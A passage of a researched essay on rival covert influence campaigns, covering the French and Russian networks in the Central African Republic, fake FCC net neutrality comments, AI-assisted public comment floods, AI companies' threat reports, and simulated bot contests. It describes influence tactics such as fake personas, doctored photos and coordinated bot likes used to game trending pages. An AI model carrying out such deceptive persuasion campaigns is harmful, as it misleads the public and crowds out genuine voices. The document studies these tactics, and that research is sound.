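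In the best-known pledge, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and X, promised at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 to help detect and counter deceptive AI content in that year's elections. In July, X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a video that used a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, without saying that its maker had called it a parody. The pledge was voluntary and gave nobody the power to decide whether a company had broken it.

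In April 2024, Europe's political parties signed a code of conduct for the European Parliament elections, agreeing not to produce or spread misleading content and to label material made with AI. The research group AI Forensics later found that several French parties, including the National Rally, had used AI-generated images without labels in their 2024 campaigns. The signatories were Europe-wide groupings, but national parties ran most of the campaigning, and the code set no penalty for breaking it.

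## What rival covert campaigns have done in practice

The contest model predicts that two campaigns will flood a space with messages even if neither gains by it. Real opponents might do less harm, for instance by ignoring each other or giving up when nobody responds. A few rivalries between covert campaigns have been exposed, and they show how opponents have treated each other and the people around them. Most of these campaigns relied on hired staff and simple scripts, so they are better evidence of how rivals behave than of how much AI agents can do.

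### France and Russia in the Central African Republic

On 15 December 2020, 12 days before an election in the Central African Republic, Facebook removed two networks of fake accounts that had spent most of the year competing for influence there. Russian mercenaries and mining companies were operating in the country, a former French colony. Facebook accused both networks of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for groups of accounts that work together and mislead people about who they are.

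Facebook linked one network to people associated with the French military. It linked the other to people who had taken part in earlier operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman behind the Wagner mercenary group and the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm". Facebook shared both sets of accounts with the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, before the takedown. Graphika's *More-Troll Kombat* (2020) reports the two teams' findings. Neither Facebook nor the two teams attributed the French network to the French state.

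| | French network | Russian network |
|---|---|---|
| **Facebook accounts** | 84 | 63 |
| **Facebook pages** | 6 | 29 |
| **Facebook groups** | 9 | 7 |
| **Instagram accounts** | 14 | 1 |
| **Largest audience for a page or group about the country** | 34 members | 50,000 followers |

These totals include work elsewhere. Most of the French network dealt with Mali, while the Russian one also ran pages in South Africa.

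The French operators began posting about the Central African Republic in early 2019, mainly in praise of French and European aid. In July, a Prigozhin mining company sponsored a children's cartoon in which a Russian bear rescues a lion, representing the Central African Republic, from hyenas representing France and the United States. The French operators changed their focus after Facebook removed several Prigozhin networks in Africa on 30 October. Within three weeks they had released a video mocking a Russian who pays for a news article, and had used a fake account with a photo of Muhammad Ali to create a group called "Anti fake news Centrafrique". From then on they wrote almost entirely about Russian trolls. In December they answered the lion cartoon with their own cartoon about a Russian troll named Tatiana who gets the country's name wrong.

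Between January and March 2020, the Russian operators created more than 40 new accounts and pages about the country. The two sides soon posted in the same Facebook groups and exposed each other. In late January the main French persona, "Martin Kossipé", denounced a page as the work of Russian trolls because it listed a Russian phone number. In May a Russian persona, "Eric Humez", wrote that Kossipé had tried to recruit him to write articles against Russia and was probably a French agent. The recruitment attempt has not been independently confirmed, since the only source for it is a fake account.

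Both sides imitated professional fact-checkers. They ran reverse image searches to find stolen photos and posted the screenshots as proof. One Russian operator left a Cyrillic timestamp in a screenshot, which revealed the browser's language. The two sides also shared some of each other's posts, and at least four French accounts became Facebook friends with at least three Russian ones. Graphika could not explain this, though it may have been camouflage or a way to watch the other side.

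The French operators faked evidence too. They took a photograph of Russian military medics arriving in Kyrgyzstan to help with COVID-19, flipped it, changed the colours and presented it as 1,000 mercenaries landing secretly in Africa. They posted it in their own anti-fake-news group, among other places. They also inserted the silhouette of an armed white man into a photograph of Congolese gold miners. The Russian operators posted a letter on United Nations notepaper that accused France of selling weapons to militias for "money, diamonds, gold or organs". The investigators found no other copy of it online and suspected a forgery.

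The case is strong evidence that rivals copy each other. The French operators set out to fight fake accounts but ended up using their own, along with national caricatures and doctored photographs. Graphika's team concluded that the two operations grew more alike the longer they ran. However, the investigators found no French posts about candidates or the coming election, while the Russian operators campaigned openly for President Faustin-Archange Touadéra and against a rival.

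The evidence of escalation is weaker. *More-Troll Kombat* treats the Russian accounts created in early 2020 as probable replacements for the accounts that Facebook had removed in October, although they look like a response to the French campaign. The French push also followed that takedown, not an increase in Russian posting. The quarrel became more personal and elaborate, but the record does not show either side posting more because the other did. Each side responded to the other mostly by changing the subject of its posts.

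### Small audiences and accused bystanders

Few people seem to have paid attention to the contest between the two networks. Posts from both networks in the contested Facebook groups typically got one like or none. The most popular video on the French operators' YouTube channel about the country had 151 views, although the operators reposted their material widely, in some cases 31 times. Few people outside the two networks reacted to the French posts.

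The Russian network appeared to have a larger audience. Its page for President Touadéra had 50,000 followers, though operators can inflate such figures. The network also spent about $38,000 on advertising. One promoted post on the Touadéra page drew about 3,600 reactions, compared with 100 to 300 for an ordinary post.

The two networks had similar numbers of accounts, but the largest Russian page on the country had nearly 1,500 times the audience of the largest French group. Comparing the number of accounts would therefore have been misleading. Most of the president's followers probably never saw a French reply, so if the Russian posts persuaded any of them, the French campaign could not have cancelled the effect.

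People outside both networks also became targets. Humez named three accounts as French agents, but only two belonged to the French network. The Russian operators were especially hostile to Corbeau News, a Central African outlet that criticized Russia and showed no sign of belonging to either operation. Several Russian accounts called it fake news. In March 2020, one of them claimed to be a repentant Corbeau journalist, and other Russian accounts spread this false confession. Operators on both sides also used photographs stolen from strangers, including a Czech fitness coach and a Nigerian social media user, for their personas.

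All of this is documented, because the investigators could count accounts, followers and reactions and compare the accusations with Facebook's lists. Graphika also inferred that fake accounts and manipulated evidence are likely to deepen suspicion of online discussion, increase polarisation and make it harder for people to agree on the basis of evidence. But nobody surveyed Central Africans before and after the campaigns, or checked whether readers of Corbeau News lost faith in it. An effect in that direction is plausible, since false accusations give people a reason to doubt real users, but posts that got one like can't have spread much distrust. The larger danger probably comes from many such campaigns together, or from much bigger ones.

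### Fake comments on both sides of net neutrality

US federal agencies usually have to invite and consider public comments before changing a rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. After a three-year investigation, the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

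The fakes came from three main sources:

- Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal.
- A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments against repeal.
- Somebody whom the investigators could not identify submitted another 1.6 million against repeal, many with addresses outside the United States.

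There were about 8.5 million fake comments on one side and 9.3 million on the other. The industry campaign paid roughly 49 cents per fake comment. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, notes in its summary that the student used software to make up names, which presumably took some time but little money. So one teenager produced nearly as many fake comments as a multimillion-dollar campaign, years before language models could write the text.

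The industry's comments did more harm to individuals because they carried the names of real people. To find people willing to sign, the organisers hired firms that collect contact details for marketing. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes an advertising company that claimed to have recruited more than 1.5 million people. It had copied about 1.4 million names from records that hackers had stolen and put online, and took most of the rest from an earlier FCC campaign. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, but criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million.

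The case shows two mass submissions to the same docket, as the contest model predicts, but neither account of the findings suggests that either the student or the industry was responding to the other.

FCC chairman Ajit Pai (2018) told a congressman in a letter that the agency didn't decide policy by counting comments, since that would require "calculators" in place of commissioners. He said the agency had never checked commenters' identities, and that it neither relied on nor cited comments that merely stated support or opposition. He added that it had invited people who complained of impersonation to file a statement in the public record. Decker reports in *FCC says fake comments won't delay its net neutrality repeal* that the agency's final order also rejected calls to postpone the decision over fake names. Vice found that the final rule cited no consumer comments.

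If numbers had no effect on the agency, as Pai said, then the exponent r in the contest model was zero and neither side had any reason to send fakes. The senders may have disbelieved the agency or had a different audience in mind. The industry's internal documents at least partly support the second explanation. The stated aim was to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, and the campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. A rule that makes volume worthless to the deciding official will not stop a flood of fakes if journalists and legislators still look at the totals.

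Genuine commenters lost the most. *Filtering Out the Bots* (Singel, 2018) examined about 800,000 comments that the data scientist Jeff Kao had identified as unusual in their wording, and therefore unlikely to come from a form letter or a fraud campaign. It found that 99.7% of them opposed repeal, a figure that Education Week (2018) reports is based on a reading of 1,000 comments, all but three of which were opposed. Singel opposed the repeal, but a sample that lopsided leaves little room for error about the 800,000. It is weaker evidence of opinion in the country as a whole, because people who write to a regulator are not typical.

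The fake comments, by contrast, split 48% to 52%. Anyone looking at the totals would have seen a close contest, while the people who had written in their own words were almost unanimous. The two fraudulent campaigns roughly cancelled each other out, as some theorists expect rivals to do, but their combined comments outnumbered the unique ones by more than 20 to one.

Real people who had signed form letters were worse off still, because their comments looked like the fakes. Education Week notes that many of the repeated comments came from people who had knowingly used an interest group's letter. By the Attorney General's figures, more than four million comments were not fake, so about three million may have been form letters from real people. ProMarket (2021) published an argument that treating genuine mass comments and fraudulent ones alike corrupts rulemaking. The Administrative Conference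 of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, takes a similar view in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*. It expects agencies to learn little from computer-generated and falsely attributed comments, or at least something different from what they learn from other comments, but insists that mass participation is not itself a problem.

The FCC might have ignored real commenters even without the fraud, because it had said that it would consider only serious legal arguments. But the fakes made real comments easier to ignore, and outside researchers had to pick them out. Kao did this by looking for near-identical wording, a method that would miss many fakes written by a language model.

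### AI and public comments in 2025 and 2026

In the best-known recent case, the board of southern California's South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails against the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick and later took credit for the result.

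The Los Angeles Times uncovered CiviClick's role through public records, in an article reprinted as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The headline goes further than the article, which says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied that the company used any AI in this campaign, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. Clevinger confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doesn't believe the denial, and no investigator has established whether the campaign used AI.

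There is evidence that some of the emails were sent without the named senders' consent. The district's staff contacted 172 of these people and got five replies. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Staff also found an email thanking the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the district had written, and several messages that appeared to come from different people but were sent from a single CiviClick address. Planning Magazine reports that the district judged the emails suspect after reviewing their language and metadata.

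Even so, five replies are weak evidence about 20,000 emails. If the five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, since people who had never written might be more eager to reply. The total doesn't prove forgery either. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates, so 20,000 emails would mean that about 4% took part. That is several times the reply rate of the 2026 texting campaigns, but it seems possible for people who have joined campaigns before. The district called its own check inconclusive.

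The effect on the vote is uncertain too. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink, who had a commercial reason to say so, said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, many of them worried about the price of new appliances.

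A Sierra Club official told the Los Angeles Times that CiviClick's involvement "calls into question the validity of the opposition". If some of the emails turn out to be forgeries, residents who really objected will find it harder to be taken seriously, as the signers of form letters did in 2017.

Other cases follow the same pattern, with clearer evidence of false names than of AI:

- In the San Francisco Bay Area, a business-backed group used Speak4, a platform that offers AI tools, to send emails to air regulators. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least 10 that carried people's names without their consent, as Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) recounts.
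- In North Carolina, CiviClick's platform produced emails in support of a gas pipeline. Takemura reports that two county commissioners wrote back to what they took to be constituents, who had no idea what they were talking about.
- In Britain, a service called Objector openly uses AI to search planning applications for grounds to object. It then drafts letters, speeches and videos for residents who want to use them.

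The British service differs fundamentally from covert campaigns because real people ask for its help. Its founders say they had spent hundreds of hours fighting one planning application by hand. The service may still overload planning offices. The government also wants to use AI to speed up planning decisions, so objectors and officials could both end up automating their side of the same dispute.

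I can't find, in any of the American cases, a report that the other side replied with its own flood.

Supporters of the California rules instead asked prosecutors to investigate. In September 2026 the state enacted SB 1159 (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The law excludes AI systems from the "persons" entitled to comment or request records under several state laws, and bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if they send no more than an ordinary person plausibly would.

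The law bans impersonation only when it uses AI, so it may not cover the cases that inspired it. If Clevinger is right about how CiviClick worked, the ban would not have applied to the southern California emails. It also would not have applied to the firms that copied names in 2017. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis for legislators, notes that two civil liberties groups opposed the bill because they thought it would make participation harder and do little about fraud. The analysis repeats the claim that AI generated the 20,000 comments but omits the denial, which Takemura had reported about three months earlier.

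### What AI companies find among their users

Unlike platforms and regulators, AI companies can see an operator working on a campaign before anything appears in public. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that had used its model Claude to run about 100 personas on Facebook and X for several clients. The operator used Claude to write comments and to decide when a persona should comment on, like or share a real user's post. Anthropic identified at least four campaigns with different political aims. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral, and the operator seemed to value long-lived, moderate-sounding accounts over quick attention.

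The clients' aims concerned different countries, so they were not rivals. But a service like this could sell to both sides of one dispute. The two opponents would then have equally capable agents, as symmetric deployment assumes, and their shared supplier would earn more whenever either side felt outnumbered.

A single operator can also create what looks like a rivalry. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that a network of probable Chinese origin had used ChatGPT to write posts on both sides of divisive American debates. A reader who saw both sets of accounts might have taken them for opponents. The contest model doesn't apply in such a case, because the operator wants the quarrel itself rather than a win for either side.

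By 2026, state propagandists were using AI for planning as well as writing. DiResta, drawing on Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, describes Iranian operators who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova who used it to produce articles. In both cases, people used AI as an assistant, which fits the low rungs of Schroeder and colleagues' ladder, and neither case involved AI agents from opposing sides encountering each other.

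These disclosures have limits. An AI company sees what a user asks for, but often can't tell who read the result. The company also chooses which cases to publish, and it can't see what operators do with freely available models on their own computers.

### Rivalries that nobody detects

Facebook announced more than 100 takedowns between mid-2017 and December 2020, and only the Central African one showed rival operations engaging with each other. Covert rivalries may be rare, but they are also harder to detect than single campaigns because an investigator has to catch both sides.

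Suppose there are 100 pairs of rival campaigns, and a platform has a 30% chance of catching each campaign, independently of the others. It will catch both sides in about 9 pairs, one side in 42 and neither in 49. About 42 of the 51 rivalries it detects will therefore look like one-sided campaigns. In practice, finding one side may help investigators find the other, so the share that look one-sided could be smaller.

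A rivalry is also easy to misread when only one side is detected. If Facebook had caught only the Russian network in 2020, Martin Kossipé would have looked like a Central African citizen harassed by Russian trolls. The investigators treated accounts that appeared in neither takedown as uninvolved bystanders. Those accounts were probably genuine, but their absence from the takedowns doesn't prove it. Graphika's team points out that Iranian, Egyptian and Russian operations had all targeted communities in Sudan or Syria and may have run into each other there without anyone documenting it.

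The campaigns that investigators catch probably differ from the ones they miss. An operator who uses a photograph of someone as famous as Muhammad Ali is easier to find than one who doesn't, so the tiny French audience may be more typical of clumsy campaigns than of covert campaigns in general. The bias could also run the other way, since large and aggressive campaigns attract more attention than small ones. The same problem affects the evidence on public comments. The southern California campaign came to light partly because the consultant had boasted about it in a trade magazine, and the net neutrality investigation depended on internal documents that the Attorney General's office had obtained. A discreet campaign before a small agency might never be exposed in either way.

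Outside researchers now have less material on covert campaigns than they did in 2020. Twitter used to release archives of the state-backed networks it removed, but stopped after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had helped to analyse the Central African networks, lost most of its staff the same year. A fall in announced takedowns could mean that there are fewer covert campaigns, that operators have become better at hiding, or that companies are publishing less of what they find.

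## What happens when automated campaigns face each other in experiments

When a real campaign is exposed, researchers can rarely tell what would have happened without it. In a simulation, they can rerun the same debate without one or both campaigns and compare the results. This lets them test whether opposed campaigns offset each other, escalate or settle into a stable pattern. But the audience usually consists of AI characters or simple formulas, so even a clear result may be a poor guide to how human readers would respond.

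### Whether opposed campaigns offset each other

The University of New South Wales (UNSW) ran a large contest of this kind, Capture the Narrative, over four weeks in 2025. In *On Capturing the Narrative*, Vassar, Masood and Pearce (2026) describe how 108 student teams from 18 Australian universities built bots to influence a presidential election in a fictional country. The organisers assigned teams alternately to two candidates, the left-leaning Victor Hawthorne and the right-leaning Marina Castillo, so the two camps were the same size. Each team could run up to 40 bots and one account operated by hand.

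The teams competed for the votes of 4,000 simulated citizens on a purpose-built social platform. Each citizen had a profile of 40 characteristics, such as age, job and political views, and a language model wrote their posts. After each interaction, a partly random rule determined whether the citizen's opinions changed. Simulated journalists and columnists wrote news based partly on what they found on the platform, but only the citizens could vote.

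The bots published 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of all content. That is nearly 1,800 posts for each citizen, or about 63 a day.

Hawthorne narrowly won the simulated election. Open Forum's *Capturing the narrative* (2026) reports that the organisers then ran the simulation again without the teams' bots, and Castillo won, a swing of 1.78%. If that figure refers to a candidate's share of the vote and everybody voted, the swing was about 71 citizens. The organisers concluded that the bots had changed the result.

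A single rerun is weak evidence for this, because chance affects how the citizens behave. If all 4,000 had voted by coin toss, two elections would differ by 1.78 points or more about one time in nine. The actual chance variation could be smaller, since many citizens presumably had firm preferences, or larger, since they influenced each other. The organisers could find out by running the election many times both with and without the bots.

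Even if the bots caused the swing, it doesn't show whether the two camps cancelled each other out. A net change of 71 votes could mean that 71 citizens switched to Hawthorne and nobody switched to Castillo, in which case the bots persuaded hardly anyone. It could also mean that 1,071 switched to Hawthorne and 1,000 to Castillo, in which case the bots persuaded half the electorate and mostly offset each other. To tell these apart, the organisers would have to count the switches in each direction, or run the election with only one camp's bots. The swing does suggest that equal numbers of teams don't always have exactly equal effects.

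Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, made the comparisons that the UNSW contest lacked. Their much smaller audience consisted of 30 AI characters, each with an age, a job, a home, a news habit and a writing style. In every round, each character read the opinions of four others and rewrote its own. A campaign agent called the proponent had to argue that a claim was true, while another called the challenger had to argue that it was false.

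Each side could deliver 250 messages over 25 rounds, or about eight per character. The messages went to random characters, who read every message they received. Eight rounds without campaigning followed. A separate model then scored each written opinion from −1 (complete rejection of the claim) to +1 (complete acceptance).

Nasim and Fay tested eight claims. Some were false (e.g. that the MMR vaccine causes autism), some were contested (e.g. that remote work reduces productivity), and some were well supported (e.g. that vaccination has greatly reduced child mortality). They ran each claim with both campaigns, with only the proponent, with only the challenger and with neither, using the same characters, starting opinions and connections each time.

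Opinions moved even in the runs without campaigns, by as much as 0.15 towards rejection on MMR and 0.15 towards acceptance on child mortality. On MMR, this drift accounted for about two fifths of the total change when both campaigns were active. Comparing only the opinions before and after the contest would have credited the challenger with movement that happened without any campaign.

Once Nasim and Fay subtracted the drift, the campaigns roughly offset each other on contested claims. On whether social media is a main cause of worsening adolescent mental health, each campaign alone moved average opinion about 0.05 in its own direction, and the two together had almost no effect. On remote work, no campaign moved opinion by more than 0.05, and the net effect of the two together was zero. On whether economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions, the effect of running both campaigns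 fell between the effects of running each alone. This is some of the most direct evidence that rival campaigns cancel out, although an experiment with 30 characters can miss small differences.

### When an agent argues for the other side

On most of the other claims, the test of whether opposing campaigns cancel out failed because the campaign agents, both using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, did not argue their assigned positions. On MMR, 97% of the proponent's messages argued that the vaccine does not cause autism, so both campaigns were debunking the claim. On whether 5G networks harm health, only 7% of the proponent's messages supported the claim and 55% hedged. On child mortality, 58% of the challenger's messages supported vaccination.

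A model that won't argue for a dangerous falsehood is a poor tool for spreading one, but an operator could choose a different model. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories and persuaded people. Nasim and Fay's results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a false claim and a true one are argued with equal commitment. They also suggest that researchers should read what simulated campaigners write before assuming the campaigners followed their instructions.

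### Average opinion and diversity of opinion

Opinions in Nasim and Fay's population converged even without campaigns, with their variance falling by 29% to 45% depending on the claim. Campaigns reduced the variance further on all eight claims. Nasim and Fay explain that a campaign gives everyone it reaches the same argument and moves those who disagree most.

In another version, they divided the characters into two communities with mostly opposite views. Campaigning brought the communities' views closer together but hardly changed the spread of opinion within each. The simulated campaigns reached characters at random, including opponents, whereas a real campaign that mostly reaches its own supporters could widen the gap.

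It is hard to say whether the narrower spread counts as damage, because variance measures how far apart people are on one claim, not how many different arguments they use. A population could move from two hostile camps towards a moderate position and keep many different reasons for its views, or it could end up repeating one campaign's reasons.

### Whether rival campaigns escalate

Nasim and Fay fixed both budgets, so neither side could respond to its rival by sending more. The UNSW teams had a limit on accounts but could still flood the platform, and their scores gave them reasons to do so.

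Each team had two scores. The story score was meant to reward influence on citizens' opinions. Whenever a citizen changed their view on a tracked issue or their choice of candidate, every team whose posts they had read since the previous update got credit, and got more credit if the change came close to election day. Teams also gained when their candidate led a weekly poll or a simulated journalist quoted them. The engagement score counted likes and reposts, with extra weight for posts that reached the platform's homepage.

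Some teams gave up on subtlety once they saw how this worked. Of the 44 participants who described their strategies afterwards, seven said they had abandoned plans for "cohesive and subtle influence" and turned to spam. Vassar and colleagues conclude that most teams put volume ahead of nuance. Seven answers can't establish that, but the teams certainly posted a lot, averaging about 65,000 posts each.

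They blame the engagement score for rewarding volume, but the story score, as they describe it, could have done the same. If a citizen read one careful argument from one team and fifty slogans from another, then changed their mind, both teams got credit. The description does not limit this credit to changes that favoured the team's own candidate. A team that appeared in every feed could therefore get credit for persuasion that other teams had done.

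The scoring appears to have made r in the contest model high, so extra posts brought extra reward. Vassar and colleagues propose giving less credit for each additional post and more for lasting changes of opinion, which would lower r. This supports the view that the rules of the space decide the outcome, but nobody has yet run the contest under the new rules to see whether the spam stops.

*Inside the cyber competition that trains students to detect* (Mackey-Laws, 2025) gives better evidence that some teams responded to their rivals as well as to the scoring rule. Some flooded citizens with targeted messages to drown out competitors, while others posted when competing teams were offline. Several teams also set up shared servers to promote each other's posts. One team had a bot publish a post and 39 other bots like it within minutes, which was enough to move the post to the top of the trending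 page.

Criticism attracted more engagement than praise, and one finalist told the organisers that the team "needed to get a bit more toxic". *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) is about a similar pressure on language models that compete for audiences.

The winning team, from Queensland University of Technology, instead identified undecided citizens and sent them a mixture of positive and negative messages. Escalation was therefore not the only way to succeed, even under rules that rewarded it. The published accounts don't show each camp's daily volume, so it is impossible to tell whether a surge by one camp led to a surge by the other.

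Teams could respond to a rival's bots only if they recognised them. Vassar and colleagues state that 59% of respondents were unable to tell competing teams' bots from the organisers' simulated citizens, but that figure combines 27% who said they had difficulty with 32% who gave a neutral answer. Another 40% thought they could tell the difference. The survey measured how confident respondents were, not how accurate, and both kinds of account used AI, so the results are weak evidence of whether people can tell a bot from a human.

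### When one side can run out of resources

A campaign with a limited budget may be unable to respond later if it starts too strongly. In *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation*, Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim (2025) simulated a misinformation agent against a debunking agent with a limited budget. Stronger debunking messages used more of that budget. The misinformation agent had no budget limit, but its strongest messages risked being rejected.

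The audience was 50 numbers between −1 and +1, each representing one person's opinion. A third AI model judged how strong each message was, and a formula then updated the numbers. The formula let people influence each other only if their opinions were closer than a set threshold, so a high threshold let people with quite different opinions affect each other. The table shows the share of the audience on each side after 100 rounds.

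| | Sided with debunker | Sided with misinformation | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| **Threshold of 0.3** | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| **Threshold of 0.7** | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| **Threshold of 0.9** | 50% | 38% | 12% |

At the two higher thresholds, both agents gained followers and the neutral group shrank by half or more. Neither agent's effort restored the original position, contrary to what the cancelling view would predict.

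In a further test, the debunking agent sent especially strong messages for the first 20 rounds. Its share peaked at 52%, but its budget ran down so quickly that Qasmi and colleagues stopped these runs after 50 rounds. Polarisation rose sharply during the initial push and then eased. An early burst of strong messages may therefore win a majority but leave the campaign without enough budget to defend it.

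These findings depend heavily on the formula. As printed, it would push people with similar opinions further apart, which could polarise the population without any campaign. This may be a misprint, since *Simulating Influence Dynamics with LLM Agents* (Nasim, Gilani and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the simulator in which such people move closer together. A run without either agent would have helped settle the matter, but Qasmi and colleagues don't report one.

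The judging was unreliable too. Qasmi and colleagues had two models rate the same messages, and the models' average agreement ranged from 0.085 to 0.625, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because the ratings determined how far each message moved opinion, some of the apparent differences in persuasion were probably noise.

Nasim worked on both this study and the later one with Fay, but the two studies found opposite effects. Rival campaigns polarised a simulated population whose opinions were represented as numbers, but made the opinions of AI characters more alike. The messages, budgets and starting opinions also differed, so the type of audience may not fully explain the opposite effects. Still, with such different results, neither finding should be treated as a general law about rival campaigns.

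### Why neither side can settle on a schedule

Nasim and Fay tested three ways for each side to time its messages under a fixed budget. An early campaign sent them all in rounds 1 to 9, a late one in rounds 17 to 25, and a sustained one spread them over all 25 rounds. The researchers tested all nine pairings on the claim about economic growth and carbon emissions, where opinion drifted least without campaigns.

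The table shows the proponent's gain for the four combinations of early and late, which is how much higher average opinion ended than in the matching run without campaigns. A lower gain is better for the challenger. The late-against-early figure is calculated from the averages that Nasim and Fay report.

| | Challenger early | Challenger late |
|---|---|---|
| **Proponent early** | +0.06 | +0.15 |
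| **Proponent late** | +0.09 | +0.03 |

Suppose both sides plan to campaign early, which gives the proponent a gain of 0.06. The proponent can raise this to 0.09 by switching to late. The challenger then does better by also switching to late, which cuts the proponent's gain to 0.03. The proponent can now raise its gain to 0.15 by switching back to early, and the challenger then does the same, which returns both sides to their original plans.

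In every cell, one side would gain by changing its schedule. The game therefore has no pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning no pair of fixed choices that both sides would keep. Adding the sustained schedule doesn't create one, because it was never the best reply for either side.

The two sides can still reach an equilibrium by choosing at random, as players do in the contest model when r is above 2. If the only options were early and late, the proponent would campaign early 40% of the time and the challenger 80% of the time. The proponent would gain about 0.08 on average, and neither side could improve its result by changing how often it campaigns early. The timing of each campaign would be unpredictable, but neither side would have to send more messages than before.

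Nasim and Fay also replayed the deliveries to a simpler simulated audience, in which each member's opinion was a number that each message raised or lowered by a set amount. Both sides then did best by campaigning late, whatever the other did, because the last messages had the advantage. With AI characters, by contrast, the proponent gained most by avoiding the challenger's schedule, while the challenger did best by matching the proponent's schedule when the proponent campaigned early or late. Nasim and Fay suggest that the characters keep reinterpreting earlier messages, so the effects of two campaigns don't simply add up.

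The evidence for this cycle is only suggestive. Most cells in the table rest on eight runs, and the uncertainty around each figure is between 0.03 and 0.10, as large as many of the differences between them. When Nasim and Fay resampled their results, 81% of the samples had no stable pair of schedules. They also found the cycle on the child mortality claim and in the population with two opposed communities, which makes a fluke less likely.

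All four figures in the table are positive, meaning that with equal budgets the proponent finished ahead whichever schedules the two sides chose. A campaign might therefore lose to a rival that spends the same amount because its case suits the audience less well.

### Bots that undid each other on Wikipedia

The best long record of bots undoing each other's work outside an experiment comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers run approved bots to repair links, remove vandalism and do other routine jobs. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page, across 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the decade, compared with an average of three for humans.

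Some pairs of bots appeared to fight for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even well-meant bots could end up disagreeing continuously and wasting resources. They also noted that bots edit far more than people do, but a smaller share of bots' edits are reverts.

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis with data up to 2016 and examined what the bots were doing. Most of the supposed fights were maintenance. In 2013, for example, a bot made 146,614 edits to remove links that other bots had added, because a new central database had made the links redundant. In another case, human editors twice renamed the main article on relations between Japan and the United States, and two bots each updated a redirect to match, which looked like a fight between them.

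Geiger and Halfaker studied seven language editions of Wikipedia and found that bots whose edits were reverted never reverted back in about 94% of cases. Link maintenance accounted for 95.8% of all bot reverts in articles. They estimate that at most 4% were real conflicts, and probably only about 0.5%. Both had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, so they may have been inclined to defend its bots, but they published their data and code for others to check.

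In the few real fights, simple bots repeated the same edits until a person noticed. One bot shortened certain links in lists of mathematicians, and another kept restoring the longer version. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012. In July 2016, a programming error led two other bots to revert each other 41 times in four days on a page about the Central African Republic's foreign relations. Neither pair escalated by changing tactics or settled the dispute.

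*Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) repeats the claim that some bots fought for years without human intervention. The dispute over link formats shows that this could happen, but Geiger and Halfaker's figures suggest it was rare. In every real conflict they examined, Wikipedia's editors had already found and resolved the problem.

Those editors had powers that the targets of a covert campaign lack. Every approved bot has a known operator who must answer complaints, and administrators can block the bot. The operators also usually want the same thing, so a bug report is enough to end a fight between their bots. When two groups of editors disagreed about which pages a mathematics list should link to, they needed two months and 17,500 words of discussion to reach a compromise.

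The Wikipedia evidence therefore gives some support to the view that rules decide the outcome, but it doesn't show that rival campaigns would calm down by themselves. Tsvetkova and colleagues make a similar point about their data, noting that Wikipedia approves and monitors its bots, while political bots on social media often pose as people.

### How far simulated audiences can stand in for people

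People have played alongside automated partisans in a laboratory voting game, but the contests above used AI characters or numbers in place of a human audience. The available tests suggest that AI characters often don't respond to arguments as people do, which limits the value of such contests as a cheap way to study campaigns that would be unethical to run on real voters.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had worked and one that hadn't, and asked eight language models to judge every reply as if they were the original poster. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

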